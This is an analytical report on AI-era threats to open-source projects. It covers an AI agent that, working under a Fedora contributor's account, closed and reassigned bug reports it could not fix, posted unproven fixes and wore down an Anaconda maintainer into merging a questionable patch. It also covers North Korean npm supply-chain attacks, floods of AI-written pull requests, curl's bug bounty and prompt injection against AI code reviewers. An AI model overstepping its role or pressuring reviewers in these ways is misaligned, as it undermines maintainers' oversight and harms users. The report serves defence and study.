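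On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor named Nathan Giovannini and copied in two of the project's mailing lists. Williamson had been reading the activity of Giovannini's account in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, and believed an AI agent was using the account. He called the results "kind of erratic".

The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to the account, although Giovannini didn't maintain the packages and could not have fixed the bugs in Fedora. It had closed some reports as soon as it sent a proposed fix to the original project, before the fix could reach Fedora users. It had closed others as not being bugs, with comments that either repeated the report or made plausible but unproven claims. In one comment, it confidently blamed a computer's firmware and told the user to install a driver, a step Williamson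 considered difficult and possibly harmful.

The most serious problem was in Anaconda, the installer for Fedora and several related distributions. The agent had submitted a pull request that supposedly fixed a bug causing installation to fail. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the Linux news site LWN, the change only preserved an option passed to the kernel at start-up, which seemed to have nothing to do with the bug. When a maintainer objected, the agent answered each objection with another generated justification until, in Williamson's words, these "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

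Reports agree that at least one published release of Anaconda contained some of the agent's work, but they differ on which changes were released. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* says that the team reversed the merged change but that two related ones had already gone out in Anaconda 45.5. The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora* (2026) says that the disputed patch itself reached a stable release.

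Williamson caught the agent because he looked at everything one account had done. A package maintainer who saw one odd comment, or an Anaconda developer who saw one pull request from a stubborn contributor, had no reason to suspect more than a clumsy volunteer. The pattern was obvious in Bugzilla, where he traced the first suspicious change to 7 April and found regular activity from 12 May. Nobody could later trace the agent's history this way on GitHub, because its main account there had been disabled and its comments now appeared under the placeholder name "ghost".

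About an hour and a half after Williamson's first email, a reply from Giovannini's address said that somebody had stolen his credentials and that he had not been running the agent. It said he had now recovered his GitHub and Fedora accounts and would "personally handle the verification and review process". It named his official GitHub account, which Williamson noticed was an hour old. The recent emails also didn't sound like Giovannini's earlier ones and had different headers.

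Williamson saw three possibilities: the theft had happened as described, Giovannini had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled his email and was writing the apologies. Williamson said he could not tell which was true, and the evidence he gives doesn't settle it. Someone who has just lost his accounts might well open a new one, write from a different device and ask a chatbot to polish his English. It is odder for someone who has just recovered his old GitHub account to name a new one as official.

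It's FOSS reports the theft as a fact, but the mailing list does not go that far. Nobody knows who was running the agent, so its instructions are also unknown. It may have been told only to fix Fedora bugs, and have taken over reports and argued with reviewers without being told to. It may equally have been told to get changes merged by any means.

Fedora's developers could respond sensibly without knowing whether an attacker was writing Giovannini's emails. They did not leave the review to him, which could have put an attacker in charge of checking their own work, as Jia Tan was when the error reports about XZ came in. Kevin Fenzi removed the account from all its groups so that it could no longer reassign or close other people's bugs. Williamson went through the affected reports and warned the other projects involved, including openSUSE, KDE and a component of the LXQt desktop that helps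 its settings tools obtain administrator rights. He found nothing that looked "outright *malicious*".

Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, was still worried. His team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what looked like "a new eager contributor". He wrote that the preparation for a real attack could look the same, with a newcomer earning trust through harmless changes or through changes that become harmful only when combined. He did not claim that this was such an attack.

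His comparison with XZ fits the first few months of that attack better than the rest. The agent had been active for weeks, not years, and nobody had offered it the right to merge. But unlike Jia Tan, it used an account with a genuine history, Giovannini's, which went back to at least 2016 in Bugzilla. That history let the agent close and reassign reports from its first day. If the account was stolen, the theft replaced years of building a reputation in Bugzilla. The history was little help on GitHub, where the agent used new accounts and the Anaconda team took it for a beginner.

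The possibility of theft restarted an argument about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Someone recalled on the Fedora mailing list that, after XZ, developers had discussed making it compulsory but only recommended it. Fedora has since made it compulsory for "provenpackagers", trusted contributors who may change almost any package. Maxwell (2026), in *Two-factor authentication required for provenpackager members*, gave them until 24 September to comply or lose that status. The rule protects the accounts that could be used to do the most damage, but it would not necessarily have stopped this agent, because much of the agent's activity was in Bugzilla, which has a separate login system.

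### Why pressure works on a maintainer

The three agents behaved very differently. Kai Gritun offered help, MJ Rathbun insulted the person who refused its help, and the agent in Fedora stayed polite. Kolman wrote that the Fedora agent's replies to his team were a little weird but plausible, and that it neither argued with their questions nor ignored them. The maintainer Williamson described as "overwhelmed" was more likely worn down by an agent that always had another reasonable-sounding answer than by a quarrel.

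A model can write each of those answers in seconds, but a maintainer has to check it against the code. Suppose a volunteer has one free hour a week and needs 20 minutes to test each new justification. Three replies would use up that hour. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), a video sponsored by Red Hat, Red Hat manager Jason Brooks argues that code may now be almost free to write, but getting another person to accept it still takes a lot of work.

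Merging is also the quickest way to end such an argument. Continuing to object takes up the maintainer's own evening, while the harm from a bad change is spread over all the users and may not appear for months. A conscientious maintainer will still object the first time and the second, but by the fifth, giving in may feel like the fair way to treat a contributor who has answered every question.

Shambaugh avoided this because he had a rule to apply. He only had to prove that no human stood behind the code, not that the code was bad, and closing the request took him little time. The agent then stopped discussing the code and attacked his motives, and a rule about contributions could not protect him from that. Shambaugh contributes under his real name, which a future employer may search for, while the agent's operator could drop its invented name without losing anything. He worried that another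 AI system, asked to assess him for a job, might find the post and believe it.

Several of these attacks depended on how confident people were in their own judgment, which is harder to measure. Lasse Collin apologised for being slow, and Sinan Can Demir doubted himself even though he was right. Maintainers are used to being wrong about code, and good ones change their minds when given a reason. An agent that can always produce another reason exploits that habit.

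Public pressure does not usually succeed at once. Of the agents described here, only the one in Fedora is known to have talked a maintainer out of an objection, and the attack on Shambaugh probably made Matplotlib's maintainers less willing to accept code from agents. But an operator who runs the same agent against many projects can succeed even if the agent loses most of the arguments. Maintainers can end an argument by rejecting the pull request without giving an explanation that the agent can dispute. In the same video, Brooks and his colleague Brian Proffitt discussed burnout among maintainers and why "no" remains a legitimate answer to a pull request.

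## Criminal and state hackers who use AI against open-source projects

Criminals and state hackers want money or access, while the person who ran MJ Rathbun seems to have wanted little more than to get the agent's code accepted. Criminals and state hackers were attacking open-source software long before AI agents could help them. It is hard to tell how much AI adds to their attacks because they don't publish records of how they work.

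The evidence of AI use in each case has one of three grades. AI use is shown if a direct record, such as a model's logs or a verified deepfake, documents it. It is inferred if something in the attack suggests AI but could have another explanation. In the remaining cases there is no evidence of AI use, although the attackers may still have used it.

### The fake company that approached the axios maintainer

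Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to exchange data over the web. In March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, and published two malicious versions of the library. Saayman described the attack in a post-mortem, and Solar Designer (2026) copied long passages from it to a security mailing list.

About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. They invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, where supposed employees shared LinkedIn posts. The workspace also had profiles of other open-source maintainers, which Saayman now presumes were fake. He then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting that appeared to include several people. He saw a message that something on his system was out of date, assumed it had to do with Teams, and installed the missing item. It was a remote access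 trojan, a program that lets someone else control the computer, and it gave the attackers his npm credentials.

On 30 March, the attackers published a package named plain-crypto-js. At 00:21 UTC the next day, they released a version of axios that included it as a dependency, and at about 01:00 they did the same for an older release line. According to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), the dependency contained a dropper that ran automatically during installation, without the developer having to start the program.

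Outsiders noticed the bad versions at about 01:00 and reported them on the project's page. The attackers used the stolen account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another axios collaborator, DigitalBrainJS, proposed a change to mark the versions as unsafe, told the community about the deleted reports and contacted npm directly. Npm removed both versions at 03:15, after the first had been public for just under three hours and the second for about two and a quarter hours.

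The two release lines normally have more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to Larsen and colleagues. Together they average over a million an hour. Only installations that included one of the bad versions ran the malware, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads.

The XZ attacker, known as Jia Tan, took 28 months to get from a first patch to a backdoored release, while the axios attackers took about two weeks. AI probably had little to do with the difference. Jia Tan had to earn the right to publish releases, whereas the axios attackers stole a maintainer's access. But the real axios maintainers were still there to raise the alarm.

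### Whether AI helped to deceive him

Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, attribute the axios attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals money. The malware was an updated version of a backdoor the group had used before, and somebody had connected to the attackers' server through a network node that the group had also used. Datadog Security Labs found that the methods did not match those of TeamPCP, the group suspected of attacking Trivy that month. This is good evidence of who carried out the attack, but none of it concerns AI, and Larsen and colleagues do not mention AI.

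Saayman wrote that the approach mimicked one Google had already documented. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes that earlier case, in which the group lured a victim in the financial technology business to a fake Zoom meeting. The victim reported seeing a video of another company's chief executive that appeared to be a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The attackers then faked an audio problem and supplied "troubleshooting" commands that installed malware. The investigators could not recover forensic evidence that AI had produced the video, but they write that the group is known to edit images or videos with AI for such deceptions, and to use Google's Gemini models to develop tools and research targets.

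The evidence that the attackers used AI against axios is therefore weak, and it concerns only the deception. It consists of the group's habits and Saayman's remark that the attackers had cloned the founder's "likeness", by which he may have meant a deepfake that spoke to him or just a photograph copied from LinkedIn.

Even a proven deepfake would explain only part of the attack's success. The company's logo, its LinkedIn posts and a workspace full of colleagues also deceived Saayman, and people can fake all of these without AI. With a model, it could take much less work to keep up a similar group of fake colleagues for many maintainers at once. One successful deception isn't evidence of how many others the group was attempting.

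### What Amazon found in the North Korean attacks

On 29 July 2026, MeriTalk reports, Amazon linked the axios attack to three earlier ones. In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, updated in August, AWS blames the same group for compromising the npm packages typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Amazon has medium confidence in this attribution, which it bases on reused code, similar installation scripts and the servers that controlled the malware.

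Few people downloaded the malicious version of typo-crypto, and Amazon thinks the group was probably practising. The later attacks were much larger. Amazon cites Wiz's estimate that the malicious versions of debug and chalk affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. The attackers compromised these two packages and axios by deceiving a trusted maintainer. The August update clarified that typo-crypto was not compromised this way.

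In the same report, Amazon argues that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like. Defenders used to catch many of them by their broken language, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware. According to Amazon, attackers can now generate thousands of lines of tidy, well-commented code, with convincing documentation, a plausible change history and invented maintainers. But Amazon does not report finding any of these newer features in the four North Korean attacks, and it names no other package that has them. The report contains good evidence that one group was behind the attacks, but none that the group used AI to write the code.

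Tidy code and good documentation are weak evidence of AI use, because careful programmers produce them too. A plausible contribution history is also weak evidence, since Jia Tan had one at XZ. Clumsy code doesn't rule AI out either. A model probably wrote much of the prt-scan attacker's code, which contained basic errors. Inman and Hernandez found useless settings in one of UNC1069's programs and took them as a sign of an unskilled developer.

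Amazon also describes attackers who publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months before they misuse it. AI could help a great deal with this, since a model can do the tedious maintenance work at low cost. Amazon lists debug, chalk and axios alongside XZ as examples of this patient approach. Axios is a poor example, because the attackers spent two weeks deceiving one man and contributed nothing to the project.

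### The malicious package in a trading agent

A different North Korean campaign shows stronger signs of AI use. The security company ReversingLabs found a malicious npm package, @validate-sdk/v2, in the code of an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent. The package posed as a data-checking tool, but it stole secrets and gave the attackers access to users' crypto wallets. It was added to the project on 28 February 2026 in a commit that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. ReversingLabs named the campaign PromptMink and linked it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that The Hacker News (2026) also connects with IT workers' fraudulent job applications.

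The Hacker News adds that the package dates from October 2025 and shows signs of being "vibe-coded", meaning that a model wrote it and somebody accepted the code with little checking. This judgement is based on the style of the code, so it has the same weakness as Amazon's signs.

The commit is better evidence that a model was involved. Coding assistants often add a co-author line to their commits, although anyone can type one. If the line is genuine, Claude helped to write the change that brought in the malware, but the line doesn't show who was directing it. A hacker may have used Claude to build the trading project as bait. Or an honest developer may have been using Claude, which chose the package because it looked suitable. In that case, the hackers deceived the AI and didn't need one of their own for that step. The hackers' use of AI is therefore inferred.

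Amazon warns of a related attack called slopsquatting. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for somebody to install it. Mythos 5 exploited a missing package name on PyPI in a similar way, but took the name from a company's setup instructions. As more developers let agents install packages unchecked, this kind of attack will get easier, even for hackers who never use AI.

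### How far stolen credentials go without an AI agent

Shai-Hulud is a family of self-spreading npm malware. It searches an infected machine for credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, which infect other developers. An ordinary program can do this without a model deciding anything. The first version appeared in September 2025, and AWS's *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm* covers it together with that month's attack on the debug and chalk packages. A campaign whose operators call it Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April 2026, according to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. The security company Socket suspects that TeamPCP is behind it.

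On 11 May, that campaign apparently reached TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. A simple script can publish at that rate, about one version every four seconds.

The attacker combined three known kinds of weakness, according to an advisory from GitLab. One was a workflow that ran a stranger's code under GitHub's privileged trigger, the same mistake that exposed Trivy. This let the attacker tamper with the cache, where the build system stores files to speed up later runs. When a trusted run used those files, the attacker's code took a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account, stresses that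 nobody stole the project's npm tokens, which means that even perfectly guarded passwords would not have protected the releases.

OpenAI, whose agents began flooding RubyGems on the same day, was one of the victims. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no sign that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. OpenAI had been tightening its defences since the axios attack, but the two devices didn't yet have the new settings. Grafana Labs was also a victim, and its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026)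 states that the losses were confined to its GitHub environment.

None of these accounts contains evidence of AI use. An agent might have helped find TanStack's faulty workflow, as hackerbot-claw found others, or work out how to combine the weaknesses. But it would have been of little further help once the attacker could publish under TanStack's name.

### The UK cyber agency's judgement

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can judge the general trend better than any one project can because it sees attacks on many kinds of organisation. It published its assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency has seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. Many attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model operate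 hacking tools. The developers of these frameworks meant them for authorised security tests, but criminals combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

According to the NCSC, these frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But it has only seen attackers exploit known weaknesses, and it judges that the frameworks offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It also finds the activity noisy, which makes it easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

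The assessment isn't specifically about open source, but it fits the prt-scan campaign well, since that campaign was a noisy search for one known mistake. An old weakness can still become much more dangerous for a maintainer when searching for it becomes easy. Trivy's faulty workflow was public for four months before the first known attack on it, and the NCSC warns that AI can now find in minutes what might once have gone unnoticed for years.

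The judgement fits the axios attack less well, because a friendly conversation with one maintainer is harder to detect than a scan of thousands of servers, whether a person or a model writes the messages.

The November judgement of "not novel" also describes only the attacks seen so far. A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". This was only a test, and criminals may not have access to those models, but the result makes the November judgement a poor guide to attacks in 2027.

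### What would change the grades

| Case | AI use by the attackers | Evidence that would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| typo-crypto, debug and chalk | No evidence | Prompts left in the malware, or an AI company's records of the group's work on it |
| Axios | Inferred, for the deception only | A recording of the Teams meeting, or proof that the attackers used only copied photographs |
| PromptMink | Inferred | Anthropic's records of the session behind the commit, and the identity of the person directing it |
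| TanStack | No evidence | The attacker's files or messages, if they showed a model planning the attack or writing the code |
| hackerbot-claw and prt-scan | Inferred | Logs of what the model did and what its operator told it to do |

None of these cases reaches the top grade of evidence, unlike the attacks by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents, which reach it because the organisations running the models had logs or could confirm that the agents were theirs. Outsiders know much more about AI attacks that nobody ordered than about attacks that criminals may have planned.

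AI companies could fill part of this gap. Google, for example, has reported on UNC1069's use of its Gemini model. But a hacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no records with any company, and the NCSC already counts cheap open models among the causes of the autumn's rise in attacks. As more hackers switch to open models, a grade of "no evidence" will become a weaker reason to think that an attack was carried out without AI.

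## The flood of AI-written contributions and the rules projects adopted

GitHub argued in February 2026, in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, that most people who contribute to open-source projects act in good faith. They want to help, to learn, or to have some accepted code to show an employer. With AI they can now produce a change in seconds, and many of these changes are useless. Maintainers call the useless ones "AI slop", a term for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Slop contains no malware, but it takes up time that maintainers could spend checking other changes for malware.

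### How harmless changes use up a reviewer's time

Suppose a project's maintainers have ten hours a week to review 20 pull requests, or 30 minutes for each. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Then 40 careless AI-written pull requests a week start to arrive as well. Each takes its sender one minute, and a maintainer needs nine minutes to establish that it is worthless, so the senders spend 40 minutes in total and the maintainers spend six hours. That leaves four hours for the original 20 pull requests, or 12 minutes each. If one of those 20 contains a hidden dropper that takes 20 minutes to find, the maintainers would have found it before but will now probably miss it, even if the attacker sent none of the other 40.

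A rule that lets maintainers reject a careless pull request in one minute instead of nine would save them more than five hours. Each of the original 20 pull requests would then get 28 minutes of review, which helps against attackers even if the rule itself never catches one.

Measurements of real reviews are less clear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers projects that receive pull requests from agents. The share of those pull requests that got no review fell from more than half at first to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. These figures count both a quick glance and an hour's study as a review, so attention to each change may still have fallen.

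### How large the flood is

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) examines about two million pull requests and issues from 294 popular projects. It uses the pattern of 2023 and 2024 to predict what 2025 would have looked like without a surge in AI use, then compares the prediction with what happened.

The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 more a week. The average project received fewer than two extra a week, so the comparison with a DDoS attack is too strong for most of them. The share of pull requests that maintainers merged was only 1% lower than predicted. For one-time contributors, however, it was 18% lower, at about two-fifths instead of about a half.

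One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests. Repeat contributors sent the rest, which doesn't fit the common picture of many strangers each contributing once. Afroz and colleagues could not see who had used AI, and they acknowledge that other changes in 2025 may have affected the figures. Maintainers who had read about AI slop, for example, may have become stricter with people they didn't know.

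Those data end in December 2025, and the problem has grown since. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. It found 1,786, which maintainers rarely merged and usually closed within three days. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level until the data ended in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of them accounted for 42% of the total. Most maintainers who close a bad pull request probably don't label it, so the true number must be much higher. Part of the rise may come from maintainers adopting the label.

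### What maintainers would do about it

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and drew 11 strategies from their answers. They then asked 229 people who work on open-source projects how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Strategy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Run stricter automated tests before anyone reviews a change | Low | 73% |
| Close changes with obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite, without review | Low | 71% |
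| Check that contributors understand their own change | Medium | 67% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky changes by signs such as the age of the account | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge what a contributor intends before judging the code | High | 43% |
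| Require proof of identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

No strategy that takes a lot of effort won a majority of respondents. The least popular of these, sharing the work among more people, is the only one that would add human attention instead of rationing it. It needs volunteers, and most projects have too few. The survey measured what people are willing to do, and nobody has yet tested which of these strategies keeps out bad code.

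### How often AI use leaves a trace

A rule about AI use is easier to enforce if maintainers can tell who has used AI. In June 2026, Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, published a census of 12 coding agents, based on an archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories. They looked for four kinds of trace:

- an account that belongs to the agent
- a standard phrase in the commit message, such as a line that names the agent as co-author
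- a tag that developers add to their own names
- a settings file for the agent in the project

The agents that left traces in commits produced more than 320,000 commits a month at the peak. Among projects with at least one such commit, the agents' share of activity rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

These totals are lower bounds, and they depend heavily on where researchers look. By late 2025 Khosravani and Mockus could attribute 850,157 commits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 3.3% of them came from the agent's own account, so a search for that account alone would have missed nearly all of them.

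The researchers classed eight of the 12 agents as visible mainly or only through settings files. That count is less reliable because, for five of the eight, they had not searched the commits in that part of the census. When they searched a later copy of the archive, they found two of the eight in commits: Devin in 215,998 and GitHub Copilot's autonomous coding agent in 1,127,201, more than any other agent. The classification is more reliable for Cursor and Windsurf, because the researchers searched for their commits and found none. Nobody can count the uses of AI that leave no trace, and anyone who wants to hide an agent can delete the line that names it.

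AI authorship also doesn't reliably indicate bad code. Projects later reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, although they reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, slightly more often than human ones. These figures cover only changes that projects had accepted, so they provide little evidence about the low-quality AI contributions that maintainers reject.

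### What happened at curl

Curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported real vulnerabilities in it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine by early July, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. About a fifth were AI slop, and he suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too.

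Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Only one report in 20 was genuine, so the curl team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for the project.

Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. He also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, but decided that was a mistake and returned on 1 March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again* explains why). The slop then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. In April he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, that nearly all the people submitting them had used AI, and that 15% to 16% of the reports described genuine vulnerabilities. By late May curl was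 getting more than one report a day.

In his weekly email of 5 June, Stenberg said he had apologised to the project's mailing list for not merging more of the waiting pull requests. The security reports had kept him from reviewing them. This is the same effect as in the worked example, except that good reports caused it. Stenberg rejects some people's advice to ignore anything that looks AI-written. He says such reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave users exposed.

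Curl took no vulnerability reports in July, a pause Stenberg had announced as the "curl summer of bliss". The maintainers feared a surge of reports when they reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week. By October they were overloaded again. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

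In early November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join reported 45 possible vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. By then they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 found through curl's bug bounty in almost seven years.

Ending the bounty may have reduced the slop, since reports dropped sharply in February. But curl changed platforms at the same time, and other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports. Better AI models probably explain more of the later improvement. When Stenberg asked other maintainers in April, people from more than 20 projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, said they were seeing the same trend.

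### Rules about who may contribute

Many projects now have written rules on AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code, usually with conditions, and 14.9% forbid it. The rules work much better on contributors who are honest but careless than on those who lie.

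The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans on AI-written contributions. *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy* quotes its rules, which forbid using language models for bug reports, pull requests and comments, even for translation. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation defends the rules in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), noting that a successful project eventually gets more pull requests than it can process. Honest people who read the ban will stay away or write the code unaided, and if they missed it, a maintainer can close their pull request without studying it. However, the project also loses good work from people who obey the rule. Contributors can evade the ban by denying that they used AI, and the census shows how hard that is to check.

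**Disclosure and human responsibility.** The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code if the contributor marks it with an "Assisted-by" tag and a human signs off on it and takes responsibility for it. Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied require disclosure, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. Having to sign off may prompt a careless contributor to read the code first, and reviewers can see from the tag that AI was used. But a dishonest contributor will leave out the tag and can sign with a false name. Jia Tan took responsibility for every commit to XZ but couldn't be held accountable because nobody knew who Jia Tan was.

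Many contributors don't disclose AI use. Raskin and colleagues found that contributors disclosed it in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers marked as slop. Some of these projects may not have asked for disclosure, and maintainers may be less likely to apply the label when contributors disclose AI use. Projects' disclosure rules also conflict. Some require a tag in the commit message, while others forbid the co-author line that certain agents add automatically, so an honest contributor who follows one project's rule can break another's.

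Ghostty, a terminal program, has moved towards accepting code only by invitation, after a discussion. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch, a system in which trusted maintainers must vouch for people before they can take part. This keeps out careless strangers until somebody knows them, and it slows down liars, who have to convince a person and not just fill in a form. A patient liar can still do that, and Lasse Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan by the middle of 2022. If projects start to accept each other's endorsements, one maintainer's mistake could let an attacker into many projects.

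Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux machines, uses a GitHub setting that caps how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Homebrew's Mike McQuaid says that enthusiastic users had long sent in many near-identical pull requests, and that AI made this worse. The cap forces these users to choose their best work. It doesn't stop someone who sends only one pull request, and most of the contributors Raskin and colleagues counted had sent just one that maintainers marked as slop. The cap would hardly have slowed Kai Gritun, who rarely sent a project more than one, and a dishonest contributor can get around it by opening a second account.

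**Blocking outside submissions.** Since February, GitHub has let projects turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators, meaning people the project has already given access. Curl's July pause temporarily applied the same idea to vulnerability reports. Closing pull requests to outsiders blocks every careless or deceptive one they might send, including those meant to make a build system run malicious code before anyone has read it, as hackerbot-claw's were. But it gives no protection against an attacker who already has access, like Jia Tan in 2024, or one who steals a maintainer's account, as happened at axios.

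By the end of June, GitHub also let projects restrict who may open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026). GitHub is exploring ways to detect people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, a pattern no single project can see. This would help against both careless and dishonest contributors.

GitHub also plans to exempt people from the cap automatically if they have, for example, an old account or an earlier merged pull request in the project. Regular contributors would no longer have to wait for a maintainer to add them to a list. But the exemption could also help attackers, who can steal an old account or get one small fix merged more easily than they can win a maintainer's trust.

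### Whether closed doors cost a project its next maintainers

Afroz and colleagues warn that projects may adopt protections that slowly destroy them. Maintainers usually start as strangers who submit something small and imperfect, so a rule that turns away careless strangers will also turn away many beginners. The harm takes years to appear because a project can look healthy while its current maintainers stay. GitHub concedes that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors.

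This is also a security problem, because a project that recruits nobody for five years could end up depending on one exhausted maintainer, as XZ did.

Afroz and colleagues propose that projects keep accepting contributions from newcomers but ask them for a small proof of engagement. A contributor might have to explain why the change is needed, how it works and which alternatives they considered. Someone who has worked on the code can answer in a few minutes, but so can an agent. The agent in Fedora's bug tracker had a plausible reply to every objection, and Afroz and colleagues leave the question of how soon agents will learn to pass such tests to future research.

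A more convincing reply is that accepting contributions from anyone had already stopped producing maintainers the way it used to. The researchers quote experienced contributors who mentor newcomers. One said that a beginner's patch used to reveal what its author had misunderstood, which gave the mentor something to teach, and that language models now hide those gaps. Another felt they were "doing free work for robots". If the person behind a pull request isn't learning anything, the project loses no future maintainer by closing it. But some of those people are learning, and a maintainer with 12 minutes can't tell which ones.

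Projects also lose existing maintainers when the work becomes unbearable. According to one message on the mentors' mailing list, several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. After curl's break, Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that he and his colleagues had remembered why they enjoyed open source. With no vulnerability reports to handle, they had time to review some of the waiting pull requests. The queue still grew while people were on holiday, and they cleared the excess when they came back.

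Nobody yet knows whether projects with strict AI policies recruit fewer maintainers than those with lenient ones. Most of the policies may be too recent to show an effect. Of the 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 date from 2026, and becoming a maintainer can take more than a year, as it did for Jia Tan, who was trying hard.

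## AI reviewers as a defence, and attacks on them

A maintainer who is short of time can have an AI reviewer read a pull request first. It doesn't get tired and can often answer within a minute or two. But it reads text written by the contributor, who may have included instructions for the reviewer.

### What an AI reviewer reads and what it can do

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI code review tools usually work. When somebody opens a pull request, the tool collects the changed lines, the surrounding code and sometimes a map of which parts of the project depend on each other. A language model then searches this material for problems. Some tools filter out likely false alarms or rank the findings by severity, and most post their findings as a summary or as comments on particular lines.

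An AI reviewer that can only comment leaves the decision to the maintainer. Some projects also let it block a merge until someone deals with its objection, or let it edit the code, which usually requires write access to the repository. Each extra power saves the maintainers work, but also lets anyone who manipulates the reviewer do more.

Whoever submits a pull request controls much of what the reviewer sees, including the code, the title, the description, and every comment, test and page of documentation that the change adds or alters (Chen, Wang et al., 2026, *From Verdict to Diagnosis*). A false claim in a comment, such as that the program has already checked some value, can mislead both human and AI reviewers. Prompt injection affects only AI reviewers, because a model receives its instructions and the material under review as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

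### What Datadog's reviewer caught

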